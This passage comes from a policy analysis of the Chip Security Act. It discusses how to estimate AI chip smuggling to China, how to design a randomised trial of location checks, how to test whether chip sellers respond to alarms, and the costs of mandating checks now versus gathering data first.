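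These reports would miss smuggled chips that were never subject to a check. Investigators could estimate how many there are from chips found in China. For example, Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre, and that Gigabyte confirmed it had originally shipped the servers to a Malaysian customer. If investigators identified 100 smuggled chips in China and 40 were among the 18,000 already unaccounted for, that would suggest that the 18,000 were about 40% of a total of about 45,000. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It works only if the 100 chips are fairly typical of smuggled chips, and chips found on badly secured networks may not be.

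Someone also has to combine the records. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. It also recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would make the data more trustworthy than separate counts from chip sellers.

Better detection could make smuggling appear to rise while it was falling. Suppose the yearly total fell from 280,000 chips to 245,000, but the detection rate rose from 25% to 50%. Known smuggled chips would rise from 70,000 to 122,500. A count of indictments would therefore be a poor way to judge the Chip Security Act. The share of chips found missing in random inspections would be a better measure, provided that inspectors used the same method every year.

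### A trial that could measure the effect

Simply comparing smuggling before and after the Act would not reliably show the Act's effect, because other restrictions are changing too. BIS now requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which Chris McGuire describes as a "massive smuggling hub" in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Nvidia has also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the same four countries. If smuggling falls in 2027, either of these changes could be the reason, rather than the Act.

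A randomised trial would deal with this problem. BIS could choose at random which foreign customers had to start location checks immediately and which could start a year later. Inspectors would visit both groups at short notice and compare the share of chips missing from each. They could not rely on the location checks for this, because the second group would not have started them. The inspectors should be independent of the sellers, since prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers, according to GZERO Media.

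Smugglers could distort the result by moving from one group to the other. If each group has 100 customers who divert chips, and the checks lead smugglers to replace 20 in the first group with 20 in the second, the groups would have 80 and 120. That looks like a reduction of a third, although the total is unchanged. Inspecting a sample of both groups before the trial would help reveal this, because the share of chips missing from the second group would rise.

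The trial would also have to be large. If 10% of customers without checks had diverted chips and the checks halved that figure, about 430 customers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Inspecting every customer in both groups once would cost about $13 million, at $15,000 per inspection. But detecting a 13% reduction would take about 8,400 customers in each group, and BIS completed only 1,840 end-use checks of all kinds in fiscal 2025.

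Testing the steps separately would be cheaper. With the agreement of a seller's top management, BIS could buy chips through an ordinary-looking customer, move them to an undeclared country and see whether anyone noticed. It could then see how long the sales staff kept accepting new orders. If the seller noticed 30 of 50 such moves, the share of moves revealed would be about 60%, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. This would also be a test against an owner trying to cheat, and nobody has yet published such a test.

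Nvidia's new requirement for foreign cloud providers could supply some early evidence. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could make the rollout much more informative by publishing how many chips should report, how many do, and how long it takes to explain why the others don't or to cut them off.

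### Acting now or gathering data first

There are good reasons to want more evidence before making the checks compulsory. Hoefer describes the burden they would put on honest companies, and a bad rule could be hard to reverse once companies had built their systems around it. CSET thinks location checks would help enforcement, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that putting the Chip Security Act in the defence bill is inhibiting debate about it.

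Much of the missing data can come only from running the checks. On the illustrative figures, if smuggling matches Epoch AI's median estimate, delaying the checks by a year would let in 35,000 chips that they would have stopped, a net loss of about $520 million. If smugglers bring in only 10,000 chips a year, running the checks would lose about $56 million. Waiting would therefore be the more expensive mistake, unless the checks also drove away a lot of legitimate business.

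A better estimate of total smuggling might not change the decision, because the break-even volume of 36,000 is only about a third of the low end of Epoch AI's interval. Evidence that sellers ignore alarms could change the decision, because the break-even volume would then be five times higher. So testing how sellers respond to alarms seems more urgent than refining the smuggling estimates.

CSET suggests a middle course in which companies first choose their own method, and BIS could require whichever worked best after a testing period. CSET would allow only methods that are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and finds that only physical inspections and network checks currently meet all four criteria. Limiting companies to these two methods is much safer than following Huizenga's amendment, which also accepts written confirmations.

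If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, Commerce will have a year to write the rule, which will be enough time to test sellers' responses and inspect a random sample of customers. Grunewald and Fist also recommend collecting better information while closing gaps in enforcement, and suggest that a joint team from Commerce and the intelligence agencies do the analysis. The first inspections should come before the rule takes effect, because after that every foreign customer will have to use the checks, leaving no group without them for comparison.
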